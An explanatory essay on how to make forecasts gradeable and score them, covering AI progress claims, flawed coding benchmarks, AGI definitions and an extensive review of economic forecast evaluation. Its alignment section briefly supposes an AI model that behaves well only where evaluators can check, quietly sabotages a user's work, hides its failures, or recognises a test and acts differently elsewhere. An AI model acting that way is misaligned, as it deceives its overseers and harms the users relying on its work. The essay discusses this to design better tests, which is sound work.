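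A gradeable version of the first forecast might have read: "In the 30 days to 10 September 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code, excluding automatically generated files. Anthropic will publish the count and its method by the end of the year. If it doesn't, the forecast fails. Probability: 65%." The 65% is Greenblatt's guess at what Amodei believed. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic publish such figures in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models, because he trusts those more than interview remarks.

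### When the measure breaks

Suppose someone forecast in 2025 that an AI would score 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2026. This looks like a good criterion because the benchmark consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects, and an AI solves one by writing a fix that passes the project's tests. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers stop using the benchmark, which OpenAI itself released in August 2024.

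Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI reviewed the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. An AI that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84% at most.

OpenAI also found that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models' training data included some of its problems. A model that has memorized a project's published fix can pass a faulty test that would reject a different but correct solution. A score of 90% could therefore reflect memorization more than skill, in which case the forecast would be graded correct for the wrong reason.

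Scores also depend on who runs the test. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels the benchmark "Flawed" and covers only 484 of its 500 problems. In February 2026, Epoch AI also made a major upgrade to the software that models use to work on the problems. The same model could therefore reach a threshold in its developer's tests but not in Epoch AI's, or the reverse. The criterion should name the version and the tester, and void the forecast if the benchmark's maintainers withdraw it before anyone reaches the threshold, because switching to a replacement of different difficulty would change the forecast.

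Revising a measure can change both forecasts and how they are graded. METR, whose time horizons the AI 2027 graph displayed, released a revised set of tests, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that time horizons grew faster on the new version than on the old. Partly for that reason, and partly because of results from new models, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Over a year, doubling every 5.5 months multiplies the horizon by about 4.5, while doubling every 4 months multiplies it by 8. A forecast of a sixfold rise could therefore fail on one version of a test and succeed on another. When AI Futures Project graded its 2025 forecasts, it adjusted for the new version. Grades are easier to defend if the forecaster has said beforehand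 whether later versions count.

The tests can also lack tasks hard enough to measure a model's limit. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, and Anthropic quotes METR as saying this was the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. That result could neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 40 hours, so a grader should not mark such a forecast wrong because of it.

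### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Observer describes it as AI that surpasses people "across a meaningful range of tasks", and reports that AI 2027 presents this as plausible by 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues, two of whom worked on that scenario, use the term for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Someone could reasonably argue that AGI already exists under the first definition, but the second requires much more capable AI.

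A carefully defined milestone can still be hard to observe. The group's "Automated Coder" milestone depends on a choice between human engineers and AI that no company is likely to face, so a grader would have to ask insiders what they would do. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a passage in which such systems match or exceed Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". That is more specific than "AGI", but a grader still has to choose the disciplines and decide whether matching a laureate includes choosing which problems deserve ten years of work, as well as solving hard problems on request.

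A question writer can avoid these problems by appointing a person to decide the outcome. An invented example is "This question resolves yes when Professor Smith declares that AGI exists." Such a question is likely to get an answer, and Smith can weigh evidence that no rule anticipated. But forecasters then have to predict what Smith will declare, and her standards may rise as the machines improve. She may also have money or reputation at stake, and she may die before the deadline.

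Greenblatt's verdict on Anthropic's code has a similar weakness, because it is one well-informed person's judgement and draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees that readers cannot check. But he published his rule and public sources, so a critic can dispute a particular step. A question that relies on Smith should at least have her written standard, a named successor and a ban on her betting on the outcome.

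### Forecasts about alignment

An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. There are few agreed measures of this, and the best-known ones assess behaviour, which can be good for different reasons. A model may act honestly because training gave it a lasting commitment to honesty, or because it has learned what evaluators can check. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company's researchers cannot tell whether their model's good behaviour is "deep or shallow", because they lack the tools to read its internal workings. A year without a disaster therefore could not confirm a forecast that a model "will be aligned", although a disaster could refute it.

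AI 2027 made one alignment forecast that seems easier to check. Its section on late 2025 said that models in real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Its examples were Google's Gemini telling a user to die and the hostile behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot persona. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

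This looks like a miss on the main text alone, but a footnote published with the scenario said that the earlier incidents were interesting because users did not seem to have prompted or encouraged them, and that people who tried would still be able to get AIs to say all sorts of things in 2025. AI Futures Project called MechaHitler a potential counterexample but was unsure how far it should count, since users had prompted some of the behaviour and Grok had produced some unprompted.

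The footnote is a legitimate condition, because readers could see it before the event. But it mentions only users, not developers, so it is unclear whether it excludes behaviour caused by a company's own instructions. The forecast also has no scale for "extreme", and July is early for a section headed "Late 2025". The fairest grade is "unresolved, leaning towards a miss", because the footnote excludes only incidents that users caused, and some of Grok's behaviour was apparently its own.

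Under a better criterion, an incident would have counted if a chatbot praised mass murder or threatened a user, at least ten published conversations showed it doing so without being asked, and two named reviewers agreed that the conversations were genuine. This would have missed other alarming behaviour, such as a model quietly sabotaging its user's work. Forecasters can cover that with a separate question about a specified test, for example whether a model hides its failures in fewer than 1% of 1,000 set tasks. This question can be graded, but a model that recognises the test could pass it and behave differently elsewhere.

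### Should vague forecasts stay on the record?

Greenblatt worried that his post would encourage executives to stop making specific forecasts, and promised to praise those who made meaningful short-term ones. His worry supports keeping vague forecasts on record too. If record-keepers collect only precise claims, a chief executive who says that AGI is "close" avoids scrutiny, while one who names a percentage and a date risks being publicly wrong. Vague forecasts also influence investors and governments. An exact copy protects the speaker as well as the critic, because people who quote forecasts can leave out the qualifications, as they often do with Amodei's "may" and his remarks about what programmers would still do.

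Vague forecasts can also be made gradeable later. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can hold the grader to a standard that the essay did not supply.

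Someone who makes a vague forecast, such as that AI will "transform" programming, can claim success after almost any outcome, and would look more accurate than Amodei if a scorecard counted both. A grader can add rules later, but this only partly solves the problem, because the forecaster never accepted them and can say, perhaps truthfully, that they test a different claim.

A record-keeper can accommodate both arguments by keeping the statement but leaving it out of the averages. They can print the exact words, mark them "not gradeable as stated" and ask the forecaster to choose a reading while the outcome is still unknown. If the forecaster agrees, the clarified version is entered as a new forecast with its own date. If not, a grader can still publish a separate verdict for each plausible reading.

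## How economists score their forecasts and trace the causes of error

People who grade economic forecasts rarely have to interpret what the forecaster meant, because inflation, unemployment and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) have official definitions, and statistical agencies publish the figures on a fixed timetable. Forecasters also publish on a regular schedule. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issues two full economic outlooks a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Forecasts and Projections*, and the US Social Security Administration publishes annual projections that extend 75 years ahead. Apart from weather forecasters, economists probably have the longest record of graded forecasts.

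Economists can also compare a forecast with the average of other forecasts of the same quantity, which is hard to beat. *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, compares GDP forecasts by business leaders with those by professional forecasters. The business leaders disagreed with each other three times as much, but their average forecast matched the professionals' because individual errors cancelled out.

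### Bias, accuracy and efficiency

Economists usually ask whether a set of forecasts is unbiased, accurate and efficient. Forecasts are biased if they are too high or too low on average, which the mean error measures. Accuracy depends on the size of the errors, regardless of direction. Economists usually measure it with the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. A forecaster who is 3 points too high one year and 3 points too low the next has a mean error of 0 and a root mean square error of 3.

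Forecasts are efficient if the forecaster made good use of the information available at the time. One common test comes from Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz, who published it in 1969. The grader fits a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = a + b × forecast

If the forecasts needed no correction, a would be 0 and b would be 1, so the grader tests whether the fitted values differ from those by more than chance would explain. When b is 0.5, the outcomes moved only half as much as the forecasts, so the forecaster exaggerated the swings. When b is above 1, the forecaster predicted swings that were too small. A forecaster can pass this test and still be inaccurate, because someone who knows little, and so sensibly predicts something close to the average every year, also needs no correction.

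Comparing institutions' forecast errors requires knowing how each one calculates them, because the same sign can have opposite meanings. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. The Bank of England does the reverse, so a positive error means its forecast was too low.

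### Splitting the squared error

Graders can divide the mean squared error, which is the root mean square error before taking the root, into three parts:

mean squared error = (mean forecast − mean outcome)² + (s_F − r·s_A)² + (1 − r²)·s_A²

Here s_F and s_A are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the actual outcomes, which measure how widely each varies around its average, and r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

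Suppose a forecaster predicts growth of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% in four successive years, and the economy grows by 2%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The errors are 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the mean squared error is (0 + 4 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 5.5. The standard deviations are about 2.24 for the forecasts and 1.22 for the outcomes, and the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is about 0.91.

| Part | Value | What it reveals |
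|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | (5 − 3)² = 4 | The forecasts were 2 points too high on average |
| Scaling error, (s_F − r·s_A)² | (2.24 − 1.12)² = 1.25 | The forecasts swung too widely |
| Remainder, (1 − r²)·s_A² | 0.25 | No shift or rescaling of the forecasts would have removed this |

The Mincer-Zarnowitz line for these years is outcome = 0.5 + 0.5 × forecast. Subtracting 2 points from every forecast would have cut the mean squared error from 5.5 to 1.5. Using the line to correct them, which gives 1.5%, 2.5%, 3.5% and 4.5%, would have cut it to 0.25. To reduce it further, the forecaster would need to know something new about the economy. (With only four years of data, there is no guarantee that the correction would work in the fifth.)

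None of the three parts identifies a mechanism. The table would be the same whether the forecaster expected too much consumer spending or overlooked a fall in exports. Bias also differs from a direction error. Her forecasts were badly biased, but she correctly predicted that the economy would grow in all four years.

### The Congressional Budget Office's record

CBO has published economic projections every winter since 1976 and regularly reviews them. Its July 2025 review, CBO (2025), compares them with forecasts from the president's Administration, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The previous review, CBO (2023), explains the method in detail and covers outcomes through 2022. Its figures below are in percentage points, with the mean error first and the root mean square error second.

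| Forecast | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth after inflation, two years | about 0; 1.3 | 0.3; 1.5 | about 0; 1.3 |
| Consumer price inflation, two years | 0.1; 1.1 | 0.1; 1.1 | 0.2; 1.1 |
| Interest rate on three-month government debt, five years | 1.2; 1.6 | 0.8; 1.6 | 1.3; 1.7 |

CBO's growth forecasts showed little bias and were slightly more accurate than the Administration's. Its five-year interest rate forecasts were too high by 1.2 points on average, and squared bias accounts for more than half of their mean squared error (1.44 out of 2.56). The private forecasters made almost the same mistake, because nearly everyone failed to anticipate the long decline in interest rates. Comparing CBO only with its rivals would therefore have missed one of the largest faults in its record.

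The comparisons aren't entirely fair, because the forecasters make different policy assumptions. The law requires CBO to assume current tax and spending laws will generally stay in place. The Administration assumes Congress will adopt the president's budget, and the Blue Chip forecasters each make their own assumptions, which the survey does not report.

CBO's method can also miss errors in individual years, because it compares average growth over the whole period. In January 2017, CBO forecast average growth of 2.2% for 2017 and 2018. The outcome was 2.6%, so it recorded an error of −0.4 points. If CBO had instead forecast 1% for 2017 and 4% for 2018, and the economy had grown by 4% and then 1%, the recorded error would have been zero, although the forecast for each year was off by 3 points.

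CBO lists the causes of its forecast errors without saying how much each contributed. The list starts with turning points in the business cycle, such as recessions that forecasters missed, and includes oil prices, productivity, revised data and the pandemic. CBO also uses its past errors to put a range around new forecasts. In February 2023, it forecast average growth of 1.9% over the next five years and estimated a two-thirds chance that growth would fall between 0.6% and 3.1%. Where bias makes up a large part of past errors, CBO bases the range on the spread of those errors instead.

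CBO (2026) isolated the effect of customs duties on the errors in its projections for the 2025 federal budget. It first adjusted the projections for laws passed later, then calculated the errors with and without customs duties, which rose steeply after President Trump raised tariffs. The January 2025 projection overestimated the deficit by $101 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. Without customs duties, it underestimated the deficit by $13 billion, or close to 0% of GDP. Leaving out customs duties reduced the error in the June 2024 projection from 0.7% of GDP to 0.3%. Both errors were below the past average of 1.1%.

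The January projection was less accurate than the net error of $13 billion suggests. Revenues other than tariffs came in $89 billion above the projection and spending came in $102 billion above it, so two fairly large errors almost cancelled out. Tariffs explain why the deficit was smaller than projected, but not why spending and other revenues were higher.

### The Bank of England tests itself

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. He recommended that its staff highlight large errors and their sources, especially errors not caused by surprises in the forecasts' conditioning assumptions. The Bank responded in part with its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026), which covers forecasts of inflation, GDP growth, wage growth and unemployment made between 2015 and 2025. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and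 colleagues, 2026) describes the methods, and the Bank has released the code and data so that outsiders can repeat the tests.

The Bank compared its forecasts with several rivals, including the average of a survey of outside forecasters and a simple model that extrapolates each quantity from its own past values. It gave the rival models only the data that had been available when it made each of its own forecasts. Otherwise, a rival could look better just because it had used the statistical agency's later corrections.

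For inflation one year ahead, the simple model's root mean square error was about 20% larger than the Bank's, and the outside forecasters' was about 10% larger. At two and three years, all three errors were about equal. The Bank did worse on unemployment, where the simple model's error was about 20% smaller than the Bank's one year ahead and about 70% smaller for the current quarter. The Bank did worse partly because its forecasts took the end date of the government's pandemic job support scheme as given, and the government kept changing that date.

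The Bank's forecasts became much less accurate after the pandemic. For inflation one year ahead, the root mean square error rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. Its rivals' forecasts also became less accurate, and the Bank concludes that much of the decline came from a more volatile economy. That is reasonable, but the fact that none of these rivals did better doesn't prove that a better forecast was impossible. They may have made the same mistakes as the Bank, just as the private forecasters made the same mistakes as CBO on interest rates.

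The Bank's forecasts did worse on tests of efficiency. One test, similar to the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, checks whether adding a constant to the forecasts or rescaling them would have made them more accurate. Unemployment forecasts failed it at every horizon, from the current quarter to three years ahead, while inflation forecasts failed only at three years. The Bank also found that its revisions to GDP and unemployment forecasts were predictable, which they should not be if a forecaster uses all the available information.

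The Bank's mean error can suggest bias even when its forecasts are correct, because the Bank publishes the mode, the single most likely outcome, rather than the mean. Suppose the Bank correctly judged that inflation would probably be 2% but had a 20% chance of reaching 7%. Its forecast of 2% would be right as a mode but too low by one point on average. Lopsided risks could therefore account for some of the measured bias, but it is hard to believe that they explain why inflation averaged 3.9 points above the two-year forecasts in the 2022–25 sample.

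### Running the August 2021 forecast again

In August 2021, the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and return to about 2% by the end of 2023. Instead, inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. It averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast.

The Bank of England used counterfactual reruns to trace the causes of its forecast errors. Its forecasts depend on conditioning assumptions, which include energy prices, government spending plans and the interest rates that financial markets expect. Staff replaced the energy prices assumed in August 2021 with the actual ones, left the other assumptions unchanged and ran a forecasting model again. The difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of how much of the error came from energy prices. The same method works for any forecast from a model others can run, including the AI Futures Project's.

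Energy was the largest cause of the error. Wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600% over 2021 and 2022, and the Bank had assumed a price for the third quarter of 2022 that was 77% too low. Correcting the energy prices raised the forecast peak by about 4 points, roughly half the error. Most of the rest came from the prices of Britain's imported goods, which rose amid supply chain problems after the pandemic.

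| Part of the 8.2-point error | Size in points | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices higher than assumed | About 4 | Conditioning assumption |
| Global export prices higher than the staff forecast, with their usual effect on UK inflation | Almost 1 | Input forecast |
| Stronger and faster effect of those export prices than the model assumed | About 2 | Mechanism |
| Remainder | About 1 | Not separately estimated |

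The last column is an interpretation of the Bank's figures. Even if the staff had known export prices perfectly in August 2021, their model would have produced less than a third of the effect that the Bank now attributes to them. Yet the Bank's summary puts the whole effect under "other global factors", which sounds as if it were outside the Bank's control. The estimate of the additional 2 points is less certain than the rest because it came from examining the components of inflation afterwards, not from a rerun.

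The energy figure has a similar problem, because the Bank did that rerun with a newer version of its main model, which treats energy in a more sophisticated way than the 2021 version. The 4 points may therefore reflect a better model as well as the right prices. Running both versions with the actual prices and publishing both results would separate the two effects.

The remainder of about 1 point is also a net figure. The Bank's policy committee raised its interest rate by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023, but in August 2021 markets had expected a rise of 0.45 points. Higher interest rates reduce inflation, so other causes must have added somewhat more than 1 point. One possible cause is that firms and workers respond differently when inflation is very high, which the Bank's core models do not capture.

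### Why inflation stayed high

Conditioning assumptions explain much less of the error in forecasts made since August 2021. On average, inflation two years ahead turned out nearly 2 percentage points higher than the Bank expected, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. Energy prices can't account for this, because they fell further than the Bank had assumed in its forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022. Correcting that assumption would have lowered the inflation forecasts and made the errors larger.

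The Bank's main explanation is second-round effects, in which workers respond to higher prices by winning higher pay, and firms then raise prices again to cover the cost. A model that Bernanke developed with Olivier Blanchard, adapted to Britain, suggests that these effects added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The Bank had already made some allowance for them in its forecasts, which would otherwise have missed by more. It also thinks workers may have become less willing to accept pay rises below inflation, and that firms may have changed how they set prices. It has not established how much each of these contributed.

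A statistical test gives some support to the explanation based on wages. The test checks whether predicted changes in one quantity are associated with later forecast errors in another. If inflation tends to exceed the forecast when the Bank correctly predicts rising wages, the Bank has probably underestimated the link between them. For forecasts from 2011 to 2024, the test suggested that the Bank had underestimated the effect of wages on inflation two to three years later. Unlike measures of bias and accuracy, this test can point a forecaster to a particular part of the model. But it compares only two quantities at a time, so a third could be driving both, and the Bank warns that the results depend heavily on which years are included.

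The Bank's assumptions explain most of the errors in its two-year-ahead GDP forecasts. Growth was stronger than forecast mainly because energy prices fell and the government borrowed more than the Bank had assumed.

### The European Central Bank's two estimates

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area and produces its projections with the area's national central banks. It also attributed most of its inflation errors during 2021 and the first quarter of 2022 to inputs. In *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections of Eurosystem and ECB staff?*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022) estimated that conditioning assumptions, mainly about energy prices, explained around three-quarters of these errors. Most of that period came before Russia invaded Ukraine in late February 2022.

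Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic (2025), in *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, tracked the projections made in December 2021, just before the war in Ukraine. By the end of 2022, the inflation projection was off by 8 percentage points. They attributed about 70% of the inflation error to unexpected energy and food prices, and found that energy mattered more in 2022 while food's influence grew in 2023.

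The 2022 estimate of 75% covers all the conditioning assumptions behind several sets of projections, while the 2025 estimate of 70% covers energy and food shocks and starts from a single set. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure how much the share explained by assumptions changed. The British estimate of one half is for energy alone, at a single point in time, and comes from a different model, so we can't conclude from these figures that energy mattered more in the euro area than in Britain.

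Both ECB studies also found faults in the forecasters' account of the economy. Chahad and colleagues thought energy prices might have had a stronger effect than usual on other prices, and that supply bottlenecks had lasted longer than the staff expected. Angelini and colleagues found that their model had underestimated second-round effects and the links between wages and prices, which is close to what the Bank of England found. The model had also underestimated labour hoarding, where firms keep workers they don't currently need.

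### Can assumptions become an excuse?

An institution that can attribute three-quarters of its error to its assumptions may feel little need to change its model. The central banks' defence is good in one respect, because they published their assumptions before the event. Rerunning the model with the correct assumptions also measures how much of the error they explain, which an appeal to an unforeseen shock does not. The result can also weaken the forecaster's defence, as when the Bank of England reported that the right energy prices would have made some of its errors larger.

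According to a later ECB update, energy prices and other assumptions accounted for a declining share of the errors during 2022, while other shocks, such as the reopening of the economy after the pandemic, accounted for more. If assumptions were only an excuse, one would expect the forecasters to keep blaming them for most of the error.

The defence is weaker when the forecaster chose the assumption. In August 2022 the Bank of England's central forecast assumed that energy prices would stay very high, although its policy committee also considered a scenario in which they fell in line with futures prices. In November the Bank used futures prices in its central forecast. Energy prices then fell even faster, so the futures prices had been the better assumption, and the long fall in GDP that the Bank forecast in August and November did not happen. A grader should treat an assumption the forecaster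 chose as a forecast and compare it with the alternative the forecaster rejected.

How a forecast should be scored also depends on what it was for. A household deciding in 2021 whether to fix its mortgage rate needed to know what inflation would be, so a forecast that would have been right at different gas prices was no help. The Bank says its forecasts are not designed to be as accurate as possible, because they rest on assumptions its policy committee may not share. That is a reason to judge its model by the rerun, but the 8.2-point error should stay in the record because people outside the Bank used the published number.

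The best solution is to publish both the raw error and the error that remains after correcting the assumptions, as CBO did for the 2025 deficit. The first is for people who relied on the forecast, and the second is for people who want to improve the model, who should also see how the forecaster chose those assumptions.

### When errors keep going the same way

The econometricians Jennifer Castle, Jurgen Doornik and David Hendry argue that when a forecaster's errors repeatedly have the same sign, those errors contain information the forecaster could have used. On this view, a shock may excuse the first error, but a forecaster who has been 2 points too low several times in a row can raise the next forecast, even without knowing why the earlier ones were too low.

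A 2015 evaluation found that the Bank had persistently overestimated unemployment, and it continued to do so on average over the next ten years. Its errors in forecasting wages after the pandemic were also very consistent. For wage growth two years ahead in 2022–25, the mean error was 3.1 points and the root mean square error was 3.4, so squared bias made up about 83% of the mean squared error.

But correcting for past errors can make forecasts worse. The same wage forecasts were too high in 2015–19, by an average of 0.8 points two years ahead. If the Bank had then lowered its later forecasts by 0.8 points, it would have underestimated the surge in wages by even more. Unemployment has also been higher than the Bank expected since the end of 2024, so lowering those forecasts would have stopped helping.

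A run of errors also contains less information than it seems to. A forecaster who looks two years ahead and publishes every quarter has eight forecasts outstanding at any time, and one shock can make all eight wrong in the same direction, so eight errors may be evidence of only one surprise. The forecaster must also wait two years to learn how large each error was. The Bank found that, after the pandemic, its simple extrapolating model, which is continually re-estimated from recent data, underpredicted inflation about as much as the Bank did.

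Castle, Doornik and Hendry's argument is therefore strongest for errors that persist across several different shocks, as the unemployment errors did, and for short-range forecasts, where the forecaster sees each error quickly. It is weaker for the 2022 peak in inflation, because a forecaster who had added that year's full error to the next forecast would have predicted very high inflation just as it was falling.

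### Which version of the data?

Statistical agencies revise many of their figures, so a forecast's grade can change years later. The Bank of England compared its forecasts since August 2021 with both the first published figures and revised ones, taken three years later where they existed. For GDP growth in the current year, the root mean square error was 0.5 percentage points against the first figures and 1.4 against the revised ones. The mean error rose from zero to 0.9 points, so forecasts that had seemed unbiased now seemed much too low.

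This happened partly because annual growth includes earlier quarters, for which the Bank used the official figures of the time. When the Office for National Statistics later revised those quarters upwards, the forecasts looked worse, even though the Bank had not forecast those quarters. For GDP growth one year ahead, the revisions lowered the root mean square error from 1.4 to 1.2 points but raised the mean error from 0.2 to 0.6. Britain does not revise its consumer price inflation figures, so the grades for the Bank's inflation forecasts stayed the same.

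The first figures are a fairer test of how well forecasters predicted the figures reported in the news, and they allow a grade within months. Revised figures better show what was wrong with a forecaster's understanding of the economy, which is why the Bank prefers them, but its most recent grades remain provisional. Either choice is defensible if the forecaster makes it in advance, so a resolution criterion for GDP should specify which release counts.

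## Direction errors

Specifying the data release settles what the outcome was, but grading direction also requires a reference point. If F is the forecast, A the actual outcome and R the reference point, the direction is right when F and A are on the same side of R, which makes (F − R) × (A − R) positive. If the product is negative, the forecaster has made a direction error. A forecaster who predicts R has made no claim about direction.

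Direction matters most to people who are choosing between two actions. *The accuracy of European growth and inflation forecasts* (Öller and Barot, 2000) gives the example of a business that uses growth forecasts to decide whether to expand capacity. If the forecast gets the direction wrong, the business either loses market share or builds more than it can use.

### Up from what?

The simplest reference point is the last known level, but for a quantity that rises every year it is as weak as the "no change" baseline, and a scorecard that gives partial credit for the right direction would reward anyone who forecast a rise. If the reference point is the trend, the forecaster has to say whether growth will speed up or slow down. *International Organisations' vs. Private Analysts' Forecasts* (Abreu, 2011) compares forecasts of GDP and prices with a baseline that repeats the latest growth rate,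 which is a stricter and more sensible test than "no change" for things that tend to grow. A grader can also use the consensus of other forecasters, to see whether someone who disagreed with it was right.

The same forecast can get different grades for direction, depending on the reference point. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for AI companies' revenue was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The organisers, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, gave respondents figures that add up to about $1.7 billion for late 2023 and $4.7 billion for 2024. Revenue had grown about 2.8 times, and the same growth again would have taken it to $13 billion. But OpenAI's part of the 2024 figure dated from August. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, or 3.8 times the 2023 figure, and the same growth again would have taken revenue to $24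 billion. The median forecast was above the first trend figure and below the second, while the outcome was above both.

| Reference point | Value | Forecast of $16 billion | Outcome of $30.4 billion | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last level | $4.7 billion | Above | Above | Right |
| Trend, from the survey's figures | $13 billion | Above | Above | Right |
| Trend, from corrected figures | $24 billion | Below | Above | Wrong |

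The $13 billion trend is the fairest reference point because, like the Bank of England's rival models, it uses only data that forecasters had at the time. By that measure, respondents correctly predicted that revenue growth would speed up but badly underestimated how much.

Grading a forecast by whether it fell on the correct side of the consensus can also make it look better than it was. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, entered about $17 billion. Her forecast and the outcome were both above the median, so she got the direction right, but she wrote that she had "completely bombed" the question.

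### An 80% record with no skill

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether sales will rise or fall at each of 80 firms.

| | Sales rose | Sales fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She forecast a rise | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| She forecast a fall | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 72 | 8 | 80 |

She was right for 64 of the 80 firms, or 80%. But sales rose at 90% of the firms where she forecast a rise (63 of 70) and at 90% of those where she forecast a fall (9 of 10), so an investor would have learned nothing from her forecasts. If she had predicted a rise for every firm, she would have been right for 90% of them.

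Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance Part II*, designed a test for people who predict whether shares will do better than safe bonds. It adds the proportion of rises that the forecaster predicted to the proportion of falls. Here the sum is 63/72 + 1/8 = 0.875 + 0.125 = 1, which is what a forecaster with no information should expect. A perfect forecaster gets 2. Someone who always predicts a rise gets 1 + 0 = 1, however often rises happen. A forecaster who is always wrong gets 0, but is as useful as a perfect one to anyone who knows to do the opposite. Finley's tornado forecasts pass easily, with about 0.55 for tornadoes plus 0.97 for their absence, or 1.52.

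If the forecaster had still predicted ten falls but had correctly predicted four of the eight that happened, she would have been right about 70 firms, or 87.5%. That is still worse than predicting a rise every time, but her sum would be 66/72 + 4/8 = 1.42. To see whether luck could explain this, Henriksson and Merton hold the totals fixed and calculate the probability of correctly predicting exactly x falls by chance, which here is C(8, x) × C(72, 10 − x) / C(80, 10), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Someone who picked ten firms at random would correctly predict four or more of the falls only about 0.7% of the time.

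The other standard test comes from Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*. It compares P, the share of directions the forecaster got right, with P*, the share to expect if forecasts and outcomes were unrelated. If p is the proportion of forecasts that point up and q the proportion of outcomes that do, then

P* = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

In the table, P* is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.80, exactly the forecaster's score. The test divides the difference by its standard error:

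S = (P − P*) / √(V − W)

V = P*(1 − P*) / n

W = [(2q − 1)² p(1 − p) + (2p − 1)² q(1 − q)] / n

This leaves out a small term that hardly matters in large samples. For a forecaster without skill, S roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time. S is 0 for the original table and about 3.4 if she catches four falls. The normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.04% for a score that high, while the exact calculation gives 0.7%, so the exact calculation is safer when there are so few falls.

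Both tests need some outcomes in each direction. In a later paper, *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables* (2006), Pesaran and Timmermann note that S is undefined if all the forecasts or all the outcomes point the same way, which is likely for AI revenue measured against last year's level. They also warn about outcomes that persist from one period to the next, as economic growth does. In their simulations of strongly persistent outcomes, a test almost equivalent to theirs falsely detected skill in nearly 25% of cases, instead of the intended 5%.

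Economic forecasters have a mixed record on these tests. Pesaran and Timmermann found that professional forecasters had no skill at predicting, a year ahead, whether US growth would be above or below 3%. *Are OECD forecasts rational and useful?* compared 14,184 pairs of forecasts and outcomes for seven large economies. The forecasts were generally useful six months ahead, but at 12 and 18 months they were almost never better than predicting the same direction every time. Öller and Barot tested whether European forecasts correctly predicted if growth or inflation would speed up or slow down, and found that about half beat a naive forecast by more than chance would explain.

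### Five recessions out of 153

Zero is the reference point that gets the most attention for GDP growth. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and counts any year in which GDP fell as a recession. Recessions made up 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or about 12%, and the paper compares them with the consensus of private forecasters.

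| Forecast | Recessions predicted | Recessions missed | False alarms | Correct directions | Henriksson-Merton sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 | 88.1% | 1.03 |
| Consensus, October of the year itself | 118 | 35 | 33 | 94.8% | 1.74 |
| "Never a recession" | 0 | 153 | 0 | 88.3% | 1.00 |

Consensus economic forecasts made in April for the following year got the direction right slightly less often than a forecaster who never predicted a recession would have. They missed all 70 of the recessions before 2008. The International Monetary Fund did no better, missing 147 of the 153 recessions in the full sample.

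Yet forecasters did sense that something was wrong. Between April and October of the year before each recession, they lowered the consensus growth forecast for 134 of the 153 recessions, but the revisions were too small. The average forecast for a recession year began at about 3% growth, nearly 6 percentage points too high, and fell by only about 1 point by October. By the following April it was slightly below zero, still 2 points too high.

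A scale error can also be a direction error if the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of zero. Suppose a forecaster lowers a growth forecast from 3% to 2%, and the economy then shrinks by 3%. The revision went the right way but covered only a sixth of the distance from the old forecast to the outcome, which is a scale error. Relative to zero, the new forecast is a direction error because it predicted growth and the economy shrank.

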